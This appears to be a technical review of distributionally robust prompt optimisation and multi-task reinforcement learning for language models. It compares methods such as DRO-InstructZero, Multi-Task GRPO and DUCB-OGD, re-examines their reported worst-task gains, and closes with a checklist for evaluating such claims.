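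The same rule would sharply lower accuracy on a target where half the puzzles have no definite answer. TextReg might not have removed it, because it is relevant to every puzzle and so counts as broad. TARE would not have removed it either, because rewording the rule does not change its meaning. A developer could find it by reading the prompt, or by grouping the puzzles by correct answer and measuring accuracy on each group.

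### The four methods side by side

None of these methods optimises over an explicit ambiguity set, which is what DRO-InstructZero aims to do. The table lists what each one requires and what its researchers tested.

| Method | Data needed | Shift it targets | Cost | Worst case measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | Labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs | One known target | 432 labelling calls for 72 inputs; six times the calls in use if all six instructions vote | No, but the two group scores allow a comparison |
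| TextReg | Labelled source examples | Harder or related data not yet seen | 174 calls to GPT-4o per run, about $0.98 | No |
| TARE | Labelled source examples | Rewording of the instruction | 27 answers per step, plus validation of the worst paraphrases | Only during the search, on small samples; not for the finished instruction |
| SIPDO | A few source examples and a model that can write harder ones with correct answers | Harder questions | Repeated edits and retests on all earlier invented questions; no total given | No; a theoretical limit under an implausible assumption |

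## DRO-InstructZero: the method and a check of its reported results

Li designed DRO-InstructZero, published in October 2025, to optimise over an explicit ambiguity set. It extends InstructZero, an existing search method, with an adversary that shifts weight towards the lowest-scoring tasks. Li reports gains of 25 to 30 points under distribution shift, but the paper's per-task results show a much smaller average gain and no improvement on the weakest tasks.

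### How InstructZero searches

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *InstructZero*, wanted to use the scores of earlier instructions to decide what to try next. This is hard to do with text, because there is no obvious way to take a small step from one sentence to another. They search over a short list of numbers instead, called a soft prompt, which changes what an open model writes. Each trial has four steps:

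1. A fixed random matrix expands a vector of 10 numbers to the size of the open model's word representations.
2. The open model, Vicuna-13B, receives the expanded vector and five solved examples of the task, and completes the phrase "The instruction was to".
3. A closed model, ChatGPT, follows that instruction on 20 validation questions without seeing any examples. The share it gets right is the vector's score.
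4. Bayesian optimisation uses all the scores so far to choose the next vectors, 25 at a time.

Neither model is trained. When the trials run out, the search returns the instruction with the highest validation score.

Bayesian optimisation suits problems where each trial is expensive. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process, which gives every untried vector $p$ a predicted score $\mu(p)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(p)$. Vectors similar to ones already tried get similar predictions and low uncertainty. InstructZero then picks the vectors with the largest expected improvement on the best score so far:

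$$u(p)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ H(p)-H_{\text{best}}\}\big]$$

where $H(p)$ is the accuracy of the instruction that $p$ produces. A vector can rank highly because its predicted score is high, or because its score is uncertain enough that it might be.

The results depend on how the search measures similarity. Two vectors may be numerically close but produce very different instructions, so Chen and colleagues count vectors as similar if the instructions they produce lead ChatGPT to give similar answers. This worked better than a numerical measure on nine of ten tasks. On negating sentences, accuracy was 80% with it and 39% without it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Use Your INSTINCT* that InstructZero still wastes some trials, because many vectors lead to the same instruction and it can't detect this before trying them.

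An instruction can get a high validation score without describing the task. For the task of giving a word's second letter, the best instruction found with Vicuna and ChatGPT asked for a function that "returns the first character that is a vowel". It scored 62%, while the human instruction "write the second letter of the input" scored 88% with the same model. On four other tasks, InstructZero's instructions beat human ones by 10 to 82 points, but some of those human instructions were poor. The one for picking out animals asked for them in a random order and scored zero.

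### An adversary that reweights tasks

Li's algorithm reweights whole tasks instead of single examples, so its ranking of instructions can differ from a ranking by average accuracy. It draws on *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2020), which studies decisions whose reward depends on a context nobody controls.

One of Kirschner and colleagues' examples is a wind-power supplier that must promise an amount of energy for the next hour. It earns 1 for each promised unit it delivers and 0.1 for each surplus unit, and pays 5 for each unit it fails to deliver. The supplier can estimate the wind from the last 48 hours of output, but the wind may change. Planning for the recent average ignores that risk, and planning for the worst single outcome was too cautious to earn much. Kirschner and colleagues choose the promise with the highest expected earnings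 under the worst distribution near the recent one.

In DRO-InstructZero, the vector takes the place of the promised amount, and the tasks are the contexts. For each task $t$, the Gaussian process gives an optimistic score:

$$\mathrm{ucb}_t(p)=\mu_t(p)+\beta\,\sigma_t(p)$$

The method of Kirschner and colleagues would then choose the vector that solves

$$\max_p\ \min_w\ \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{ucb}_t(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t w_t=1,\quad w_t\ge0,\quad \lVert w-w_{\text{ref}}\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

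The adversary chooses the weights $w$, $w_{\text{ref}}$ are the reference weights, and $\varepsilon$ is the radius. Kirschner and colleagues measure distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, under which moving weight between similar contexts adds little distance. If all tasks are treated as equally unrelated, this becomes the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of weights.

The optimistic scores lead the search to try vectors it has little data on. They can also make a poorly explored task look strong, so that the adversary gives it little weight. Li's multiplier $\beta$ is about 2.4 at the first step and 3.8 at the fifth, so at the fifth step a task with a predicted accuracy of 50% and an uncertainty of 10 points has an optimistic score of 88%. Kirschner and colleagues compensate by using pessimistic scores to make the final choice.

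### One step with two tasks

Suppose a vector has optimistic scores of 0.9 on one task and 0.5 on another, with equal reference weights and a radius of 0.1, the value Li uses.

1. With equal weights, the vector scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.
2. The adversary moves weight from the stronger task to the weaker one. If it moves an amount $\delta$, the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{\delta^2+\delta^2}$, so $\delta$ can be at most $0.1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.07.
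3. The weights become about 0.43 and 0.57.
4. The vector now scores 0.43 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.5, or about 0.67.

The same radius means something different under each measure of distance:

| Distance, with radius 0.1 | Weights | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.43 and 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Wasserstein, if the tasks are one unit apart | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.66 |
| KL | 0.28 and 0.72 | 0.61 |

Li uses KL divergence in the description of the method, an unspecified norm in the algorithm, and a Wasserstein ball in the implementation details. A Wasserstein ball needs a distance between tasks, such as between sorting words and translating into German, but Li doesn't give one. Anyone reproducing the method would have to guess how far the adversary can shift the task distribution. A KL version was possible in principle, since *Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimization with φ-divergences* (2022)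 had already extended the approach to the family of distances that includes KL.

The printed algorithm also omits the condition that the weights sum to one. Without it, the adversary in the example would lower both weights, to about 0.41 and 0.45, and the score would fall to 0.60, partly because the weights would total less than one. The code may well include the condition.

### Where the algorithm departs from the objective

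Kirschner and colleagues recalculate the adversary's weights for every candidate. Li's algorithm calculates them once, for the current vector, and uses them to choose the next vector. Suppose one candidate scores 0.5 and 0.9 on the two tasks, and another scores 0.7 on both. With the old weights of 0.43 and 0.57, the first has a weighted score of 0.73 and is chosen. Recalculating the weights for that candidate would shift weight to the task that is now weaker and lower its score to 0.67, below the second candidate's 0.70. With fixed weights, the search maximises a weighted average and may just replace one weak task with another.

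For each task, the algorithm finally returns the instruction with the highest ordinary score on 20 validation questions, without taking the adversary into account. With so few questions, luck can inflate the winner's score considerably. Kirschner and colleagues instead return the action with the best worst-case score, calculated from pessimistic estimates. They prove that, under certain conditions on the payoff, this choice approaches the best possible one as the trials accumulate. Their proof doesn't cover Li's version, which uses fixed weights and makes the final choice differently.

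A more basic problem is that giving each task its own instruction removes any trade-off between tasks. The wind-power supplier makes one promise for all kinds of weather, so it has to trade good results in some conditions against bad results in others. If translation has one instruction and debugging another, the best set of instructions is the best one for each task, whatever weights the adversary chooses. The weights can still affect which vectors the search tries, so they might help it find better instructions for weak tasks, but they can't make any single instruction more robust to a shift. A robust objective would be more useful if one instruction had to serve several kinds of data, such as reviews of restaurants, films and household goods.

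Even the effect on the search may be small, because Li optimises over only two randomly chosen tasks at a time. If every pair of the 32 tasks is equally likely, about two thirds of the pairs include none of the six weakest tasks. In those rounds the adversary only compares two stronger tasks.

The reference weights also change during the search. They start equal, and Li then updates them with a running average based on the inverse of each task's scores, but doesn't give the update rate. For scores of 0.9 and 0.5, weights fully proportional to the inverse scores would be 0.36 and 0.64, which is already outside the original ball. A radius of 0.1 around those weights would allow weights of 0.29 and 0.71. Moving the reference weights probably helps direct effort towards weak tasks, but the set of allowed weights no longer describes the shifts a developer might expect around the observed data.

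### What the per-task results show

Li compares the two methods on 32 small language tasks. Mean accuracy rises from 71.9% to 75.6%, with 18 wins, 8 ties and 6 losses. Other measures calculated from the same table give a less favourable picture:

| Measure over the 32 tasks | InstructZero | DRO-InstructZero |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 71.9% | 75.6% |
| Worst case when tasks are reweighted, chi-squared radius 0.1 | 63.6% | 66.7% |
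| Mean of the six lowest | 29.7% | 29.0% |
| Mean of the four lowest | 25.5% | 22.8% |
| Lowest | 15% | 15% |

InstructZero scores lowest on finding what several things have in common, and DRO-InstructZero on rating the similarity of two sentences. DRO-InstructZero has a lower average over its k lowest-scoring tasks than InstructZero does over its own, for every k from two to nine. It does better under a mild reweighting of all the tasks, but only because its overall average is higher. The standard deviation across tasks rose from 26.5 points with InstructZero to 28.0 with DRO-InstructZero, whereas a search that favoured weak tasks should have lowered it.

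Grouping the tasks by their InstructZero score shows where the gains are:

| InstructZero score | Tasks | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 62–93% | 14 | 13 | 0 | 1 | +7.8 points |
| 15–51% | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | +0.7 points |

Almost all of the improvement comes from tasks on which InstructZero already did fairly well. The three translation tasks gained 11.3 points on average. Among the weak tasks, accuracy rose from 33% to 45% on reading words drawn in text characters, but fell from 48% to 38% on counting objects and from 38% to 30% on finding the length of a shared substring. Eight tasks stayed at 100%, which Li describes as showing no loss on easy tasks, but antonyms fell from 89% to 78%, the largest loss in the table.

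### The headline figures

The abstract reports much larger gains, and they don't match the table:

| Task | Abstract | Per-task table |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting sentences formally | 61.3% to about 85–90% | 63% to 68% |
| Debugging | About +25 points | 50% to 60% |
| Cause and effect | Stays above 96% | 86% to 95% |

The first two could come from a separate test on shifted data, since the ablation tables label them that way. But Li doesn't describe how the shifted data were made, how many examples there were or how they differed from the originals. The scores are also hard to reconcile with such a test. On formal rewriting, InstructZero would have lost less than 2 points under the shift, although Li says its accuracy degrades sharply. DRO-InstructZero would have scored 17 to 22 points higher on the shifted data than on the ordinary data. A shift can make a task easier, but then the higher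 scores would be little evidence of robustness.

The 61.3% doesn't match any published score for InstructZero on this task. Chen and colleagues reported 63%, and Lin and colleagues measured 53.1% when they reran the method. *Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization* (2024) reports 61.3% for its own optimiser, though the match may be a coincidence.

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. The most useful ablation here would keep the Bayesian search and replace only the adversary. Li names a suitable variant, InstructZero with optimistic scores, but the main ablation table has no accuracy for it. The table also gives no method's average on ordinary data. Its "average across tasks" under distribution shift repeats the figures for formal rewriting alone, 61.3% and 85–90%. For debugging, the second table gives the gain over the best baseline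 but neither of the two scores. The tables therefore lack the numbers needed to check Li's conclusion that the gains come specifically from the robust objective.

### Was the baseline run again?

Li's InstructZero scores match Chen and colleagues' published scores to two decimal places on all 32 tasks. Since 24 of those scores are below 100%, a new run would almost certainly have changed at least one of them. Li probably copied the baseline scores and ran only the new method.

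That makes the comparison unreliable, because ChatGPT changed between releases. Lin and colleagues noted that Chen and colleagues hadn't said which version they used. They therefore reran InstructZero with GPT-3.5-turbo-0301, averaging over three runs. On the 30 tasks in both studies, its mean accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 74.4% in the original paper. This 8-point gap is more than twice the gain Li reports for the new method. Lin and colleagues scored four of the tasks more strictly, accepting only an exact match where the original accepted any answer containing the right text. Without those four, the gap is still 6.5 points.

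Scores on individual tasks changed much more. Accuracy at listing a word's letters fell from 100% to 59%, while accuracy at rhyming rose from 46% to 100%, perhaps because the search found an instruction that repeats the input. Across the 30 tasks, the average absolute difference between the two sets of InstructZero scores is 11.6 points, compared with 6.3 points between Li's scores for InstructZero and DRO-InstructZero. Running InstructZero again therefore changed the scores more than replacing it with DRO-InstructZero did.

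Chance alone probably doesn't explain Li's 18 wins and 6 losses. If each method were equally likely to win each task, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. But a newer ChatGPT or different scoring could also raise most of the scores. For example, in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, four optimisers scored between 81% and 89% on all three translation tasks, and InstructZero's scores were within 2 points of the published ones. DRO-InstructZero scored 95%, 100% and 99%. An instruction to translate English words into German leaves little room for better wording, so a change in the model seems at least as likely as a better search to explain the higher scores.

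The scoring rule may have changed too. Chen and colleagues scored formal rewriting by the words an answer shares with a reference sentence, while Li describes scoring every answer as either right or wrong. If Li scored the new method by exact match, its 68% on that task isn't comparable with the 63% Li compares it to.

Li lists three limits: the adversary adds computation to each step, a fixed distance and radius may not cover every kind of shift, and the available benchmarks and the cost of running the models restricted the tests. Li would like to extend the tests to more languages, harder reasoning and adversarial inputs. These are fair points, but the missing shifted data and the copied baseline are more serious.

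The paper doesn't link to code or print its final instructions, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no revised version or independent replication. Chen and colleagues printed their instructions, so anyone can score them on a current model without repeating the search. If DRO-InstructZero's instructions were also available, a reader could score both sets on one model in an afternoon and find out whether the average gain is real.

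To test the robust part of the method, a developer could search for one instruction that serves several groups of data. The search would run twice with the same model and number of trials, once with equal weights and once with the adversary. The second search would have to choose its final instruction by worst-case score. Several repeats, scored on fresh test data, would show whether the adversary raises accuracy on the lowest group or only changes which group is lowest.

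### Checking a claim of worst-case improvement

These checks apply to any paper or product that claims better worst-case accuracy. Most need only the published tables and a calculator.

1. Find out what the worst case is taken over: wordings, groups, tasks or distributions. A method that guards against one may do nothing for the others.
2. Check that the final choice uses the worst-case score. An adversary that affects only the search doesn't guarantee a robust result.
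3. Recalculate the minimum and a tail average from the full list of scores. If only the mean is available, the claim has no support yet.
4. Compare the headline figures with the detailed table. If they come from a different test, look for its data, size and scoring rule.
5. Look for both methods' scores on both the ordinary and the shifted data. Without all four, it is impossible to tell a robust instruction from one that is better everywhere, or from an easier test.
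6. Make sure that the researchers ran the baseline again, with the same model version, scoring rule and number of trials. Scores identical to an earlier paper's suggest that they didn't.
7. Include a plain instruction. The second-letter task shows that an optimiser can beat another optimiser and still lose to one obvious sentence.
8. Compare the gain with the variation between repeated searches, not just with the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions.
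9. Look for a complete ablation that changes only the robust part. If the full method also has more trials or a newer model, either could explain the gain.
10. Read the final instructions and score them again on fresh data. If neither the instructions nor the code is available, treat the result as a reason to run a test of your own before adopting the method.

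## Training a model to raise its weakest task

A better instruction fixes a weak task when the model can already do the task but the instruction asks for something slightly different. On the DROP text questions, one phrase about the answer format accounted for a 43-point gap. On the seven-object logic puzzles, however, the six approaches that Fu and colleagues compared averaged between 46.1% and 51.5%, so there is little to gain from a better instruction. If a plain instruction, a rewritten one and one tuned on the weak task itself all score about the same on these puzzles, changing the model makes more sense.

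Unlike prompt optimisation, training requires the developer to be able to change the model's weights. The methods below mostly rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers. It also needs the model to succeed occasionally, because otherwise there are no correct answers to reward. A developer can test this with little compute by sampling a few dozen answers to each question in the weak task.

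One model has to handle all the tasks, so raising its accuracy on one can lower it on another. This trade-off did not arise in DRO-InstructZero, where each task had its own instruction.

### From topics to named groups

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) addresses models that are trained on many topics and then used on an unknown mix of them. Its method, topic CVaR, minimises the loss under the worst mixture of topics that still overlaps enough with the training data. In models trained on Yelp reviews and news and tested only on reviews, topic CVaR gave a perplexity 5.5 points lower (better) than ordinary training. The training data already included reviews, so the test changed only the mix of topics.

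Sagawa and colleagues applied the idea to named groups in the same year, and found that it depends on regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. A large network can get every training example right. Even the worst group's training loss is then near zero, so reweighting the groups has almost no effect, and the gap between groups appears only on new data. Stopping training early or penalising large network weights more heavily made the worst-group objective useful again.

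### Why GRPO's loss is a poor guide

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train models on questions with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward $r_i$. GRPO then calculates how much better or worse it was than the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers whose advantage, $A_i$, is positive and lowers it for the rest. If one of four answers is right, the advantage is 1.73 for that answer and −0.58 for each of the other three. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

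Older methods for worst-group training give more weight to groups with a higher loss. Ramesh and colleagues point out that this doesn't work with GRPO, whose loss can be zero both for a task the model has mastered and for one it always fails. The basic loss is also zero for a half-learned task until an update has changed the model, because the advantages for any question sum to zero.

Tasks also differ in the share of their questions that provide no training signal, so one of two equally weighted tasks can supply most of the useful signal.

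### How Multi-Task GRPO chooses what to train on

Multi-Task GRPO, the method of Ramesh and colleagues, deals with both problems. Each training step works as follows:

1. The method draws questions in proportion to the current task weights $z_k$, and the model writes several answers to each.
2. It discards questions whose answers give no training signal and draws replacements from the same task, so that the remaining questions match the weights.
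3. An ordinary GRPO update changes the model.
4. For each task, the method records the average reward $J_k$ and the improvement $I_k$, which is the change in the task's GRPO objective caused by the update.
5. It combines them into a score, $s_k=I_k+\lambda J_k$, and moves weight towards tasks with below-average scores.

The weights come from a softmax, which turns any list of numbers $\xi_k$ into positive shares that sum to one. With step size $\beta$, the update is

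$$\xi_k\leftarrow\xi_k-\beta\,z_k\Big(s_k-\sum_j z_j s_j\Big)$$

Suppose three tasks start with equal weights, and their scores are just their rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. With a step size of 1, the weights become about 30%, 34% and 36%. If the scores use only rewards, the weights keep moving in the same direction until one task has nearly all the weight. In a trial of this strict version, the current worst task took almost all the weight until another task became worse, and the method ignored the easiest task for most of the training.

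The improvement term is meant to prevent this. If two tasks have the same reward but only one is improving, the stalled one gets more weight. A mastered task has also stopped improving, so the reward term is needed to distinguish it from a stalled one. $\lambda$ controls the balance between the two terms. At 0.2, a 50-point lead in reward counts as much as an improvement of 0.1. Larger values put more emphasis on the worst task, and smaller ones on even progress.

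Replacing discarded questions is important because a task can lose most of its questions. If a batch should contain 14 useful questions from one task and three quarters of that task's questions give no signal, the method has to try about 56. It keeps a running estimate of the share that gives no signal for each task and draws extra questions in advance.

### Which part raises the worst task

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on three kinds of puzzle at medium difficulty. In Countdown, the model combines a few numbers to reach a target. Zebra puzzles ask it to work out who has which property from a list of clues. In ARC, it infers a rule from three examples and applies it to a fourth case. (This is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, not the science questions of ARC-Challenge.)

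The baselines were GRPO and DAPO, a variant that discards questions with no signal but doesn't control how many remain from each task. Testing parts of the new method separately shows where its gain comes from:

| Method | Questions with no signal | Task weights | Worst-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Not replaced | Equal | 30.3% |
| Reweighting alone | Not replaced | Adaptive | 41.9% |
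| DAPO | Replaced, task shares not controlled | Equal | 52.6% |
| Sampler alone | Replaced, task shares kept | Equal | 54.6% |
| Multi-Task GRPO | Replaced, task shares kept | Adaptive | 58.8% |

The full method beats GRPO by 28 points and DAPO by 6. The sampler with equal weights, which has no worst-case objective, gains 24 of those 28 points over GRPO, and the adaptive weights add the other 4. Reweighting without the sampler raises accuracy on the worst task by 12 points but lowers average accuracy from 52.0% to 43.9%. In that version, ARC has a weight of about 80% but supplies only about 45% of the useful questions.

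Each task had 200 test questions, so a score near 55% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Elsewhere, the paper reports a second worst-task accuracy for ordinary GRPO, 34.5%, after the same number of steps. The 4-point gain from the adaptive weights is therefore uncertain, but the gain over ordinary GRPO is too large for sampling error or the difference between the two GRPO figures to explain.

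A simpler remedy worked about as well in this experiment. The researchers pulled the task weights gently back towards equal shares instead of measuring improvement. Worst-task accuracy was similar and average accuracy was higher, though most of that gain came from Countdown, the easiest task.

The second experiment used easy, medium and hard versions of all three puzzles, nine tasks in total. The improvement term was more useful here. Multi-Task GRPO reached 46.3% on the worst task, 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO, and the simpler remedy also scored lower. Training on one kind of puzzle at a time reached at most 41.1%, and accuracy on earlier puzzles fell once training moved to the next kind.

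Reaching 46.3% required $\lambda=1.2$, while the best worst-task result on three tasks used $\lambda=0.25$. A developer would have to tune $\lambda$ for each mixture, preferably on validation questions.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on competition mathematics, ARC and science questions. The model scored lowest on ARC, with 15.0% under GRPO, 25.0% under DAPO and 37.6% under Multi-Task GRPO. Multi-Task GRPO's gain over DAPO is twice as large as in the puzzle experiments and comes from a more realistic mixture of tasks, so it is probably the best evidence for the method.

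Comparisons after an equal number of steps favour methods that generate extra answers. In the three-puzzle experiment, a step took roughly 400 seconds with GRPO, 659 with DAPO and 727 with Multi-Task GRPO. These are the results after 80 hours on two H200 graphics processors, with $\lambda=0.2$ for the new method:

| Method | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5% | 53.7% |
| DAPO | 43.2% | 59.4% |
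| Multi-Task GRPO | 53.6% | 60.6% |

Multi-Task GRPO's lead over DAPO is larger here than at the end of training, so part of its benefit is speed. It reached 50% on the worst task in 38.6 hours, while DAPO took 98. A full run of 720 steps would take about six days, so it makes sense to try a few plain instructions first.

### When the weakest source keeps changing

In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (October 2026), Zang, Dong and colleagues study how to follow the weakest source of data when which source is weakest changes during training. They found that it changed an average of 41 times per 1,000 steps in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers. It changed 31 times in preference training, where the model learns which of two responses people prefer, and 20 times in reinforcement learning.

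Those averages correspond to a change every 24, 32 and 50 steps, but individual runs varied widely. The range for supervised fine-tuning was 3 to 124, and in at least one reinforcement learning run the weakest source never changed. Some of the changes may be noise, because two sources with nearly equal losses can swap ranks by chance.

A training program sees only the loss on the source it has just used, so its information about the others goes out of date. The new method, DUCB-OGD, chooses the source with the highest value of

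$$\hat\mu_k+2C\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\ln H}{N_k}}$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is an average of source $k$'s losses that gives recent ones more weight, and $N_k$ is a count of its observations that discounts old ones in the same way. $C$ is the largest possible loss, $\alpha$ sets how much to explore, and $H$ is roughly the number of recent steps that matter. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. If the method ignores a source, $N_k$ shrinks and the bonus grows until the source is worth checking again. With three sources and 1,000 steps, the recommended discount halves $N_k$ after about 38 steps without a visit, which raises the bonus by 41%.

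For reinforcement learning, the method uses rewards instead of the GRPO loss, which avoids the problem that Ramesh and colleagues describe. Each step takes 21.94 seconds, compared with 21.90 for equal sampling.

Zang and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the average gap between the method's worst-source loss and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to $(K/T)^{1/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, for $K$ sources and $T$ steps. Halving the gap therefore takes about 16 times as many steps. Language models don't have convex losses, so the experiments matter more than the proof. The main ones compare DUCB-OGD with equal sampling:

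| Training and model | Lowest source, equal sampling | Lowest source, DUCB-OGD | Average, equal sampling | Average, DUCB-OGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 28.5% | 39.4% | 37.9% |
| Supervised, Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 24.2% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| Preferences, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Preferences, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.8% | 77.4% | 81.1% | 81.9% |
| Reinforcement, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9% | 21.8% | 29.0% | 28.7% |
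| Reinforcement, GLM4-9B | 77.9% | 84.9% | 84.1% | 87.7% |

The lowest score rose in all six, by 1.4 to 7.0 points, and the average fell in three. The largest gain, on GLM4-9B, appears to be a net gain of only six questions, because the lowest scores of all the methods tested on that model are multiples of 1/86, which suggests that the weakest source had 86 test questions. By the earlier rule for churn, a net gain of six is convincing only if no more than about nine answers changed in total.

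Of the six results, the researchers repeated only the preference result for Qwen2.5-3B, using three pairs of runs. The gain was 2.57 points with a standard deviation of 1.04, which is borderline statistically significant for so few runs.

Simpler methods sometimes did about as well as DUCB-OGD or better. With Llama-3.2-3B, fixed weights reached 80.2% on the lowest-scoring source, nearly 3 points above DUCB-OGD. With Qwen2.5-3B, however, they did worse than equal sampling. On the puzzles that Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on, an older sampling rule called Exp3 scored 21.7% with the same rewards, compared with 21.8% for DUCB-OGD.

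The paper also compares DUCB-OGD with an approximation of Multi-Task GRPO's weighting rule. The approximation leaves out the step that replaces questions that give no signal. That step produced most of Multi-Task GRPO's gain, so the comparison can't show which complete method is better. The two could also be combined, with DUCB-OGD setting the weights and Multi-Task GRPO's sampler making the training data match them.

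### Groups by difficulty, and robots

Developers can use the same approach on a single kind of task by grouping questions by difficulty. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (January 2026), Panaganti, Liang and colleagues group mathematics questions by how often at least one of eight answers is right, and update the groups as the model improves. Their Prompt-GDRO method then gives more weight in training to questions from groups with a higher loss. A separate method, Rollout-GDRO, keeps the average number of answers per question fixed but generates more for groups where the training signal is noisy. Ideally, the number of answers grows with the square root of the signal's variance, so a group with four times the variance gets twice as many answers.

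In a small test on MATH, Prompt-GDRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 33.9% to 39.6%. The main experiments report averages for each benchmark, not worst-group accuracy. The largest improvement the paper reports, 13.13%, is a relative increase in the chance that at least one of eight answers is right, which rose 7.4 points, from 56.3% to 63.7%. On AIME, the benchmark where all three models scored lowest, Prompt-GDRO scored only 1.5 to 1.7 points higher than GRPO.

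Prompt-GDRO sets its weights from the GRPO loss, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. This is the signal that Ramesh and colleagues call unreliable. Much of the weight went to questions where at least one of eight answers was right 60% to 90% of the time. If the answers are independent, a single answer to such a question is right about 11% to 25% of the time. These are hard questions that the model can learn from, not the ones it never solves. The method therefore seems more like a curriculum than a guard against the worst case, which may well be why it helps.

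*Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (Corrado, Huang and Hanna, May 2026) presents a method called DRATS, which was tested on small-grid navigation, simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, but not on language models. On six simulated bodies, DRATS was the only method to learn both of the hardest tasks. It devoted 40 to 70% of its early practice to one of them, compared with about 30% for the other methods.

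DRATS measures how far each task is from a target score instead of using the score itself. This could matter for language models too. If errors in the answer key limit one task to 60%, a method that uses only raw accuracy may keep giving it extra weight after the model has learned everything it can. The gap from a 60% target would fall to zero. But DRATS estimates its targets from the best results so far, so a task that has never improved can appear to have reached its target. The researchers avoid this on the robot-arm tasks by starting each target at the highest possible score.

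Their reasons for not training only on the worst task also apply more widely. The worst task keeps changing, which makes training unstable. Training on one task may not help the others, and the estimates for neglected tasks become unreliable. DRATS limits the task weights to a KL ball around equal shares and gives every task a minimum share. In a further test, drawing more data from weak tasks was more efficient than Prompt-GDRO's method of giving their existing data more weight.

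### Tasks outside the training mixture

Improving performance on the worst training task, like reweighting a validation set, protects only against new mixtures of the data already included. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge this and leave tasks outside the mixture to future work. Their formula includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which might help preserve its other abilities, but they set the penalty to zero in their experiments.

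The closest thing to a held-out test of a worst-group method comes from Panaganti and colleagues. They trained only on mathematics but also tested on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions:

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.4% | 29.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5% | 40.9% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3% | 43.8% | 43.3% |

Both methods beat GRPO on all three models, by 1.1 to 5.3 points. This is encouraging, but the smallest model scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions. The reported scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, which can favour a method whose scores vary more. And science questions often need mathematics, so GPQA is not a completely unrelated task.

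In their supervised experiments, Zang and colleagues also used different data for training and testing. They trained the model on collections of mathematics and general instructions, then tested it on GSM8K and IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable constraints. The gains of 1.4 and 2.2 points on the lower of the two scores show some transfer to related data, but the training covered both kinds of skill.

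Ordinary reinforcement learning on one task doesn't necessarily lower accuracy on others. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K and tested it on 5,489 questions about general knowledge, science and programming. Every trained version scored higher overall than the original model. The basic version raised overall accuracy from 53.5% to 55.1%, but accuracy on MBPP, the programming set with the lowest score, rose only from 33.4% to 33.7%. Another version gained slightly overall while its ARC-Challenge score fell from 72.6% to 67.5%, though that score varied by 5.7 points between runs.

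A much worse result is possible. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), researchers built a model with 20 competing patterns of behaviour, in each of which it answered only some of six types of question. Reinforcement learning on three of the types raised accuracy on them to about 60%, while accuracy on the other three fell to zero, even though all six required the same abilities. The researchers designed the model to fail in this way, so the result does not show how often this happens in ordinary training. But all three training tasks improved together, so a worst-task score calculated from them would not have revealed the failure.

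A developer can check for this by leaving one or two tasks out of training and then testing three models on them: the original, one trained with equal task shares, and one trained with worst-task weights. Both training runs should use the same rule for replacing questions with no signal, so that they differ only in the weights. Training can also change which instruction works best, so the developer should test each model with several plain instructions before attributing a difference to the training.
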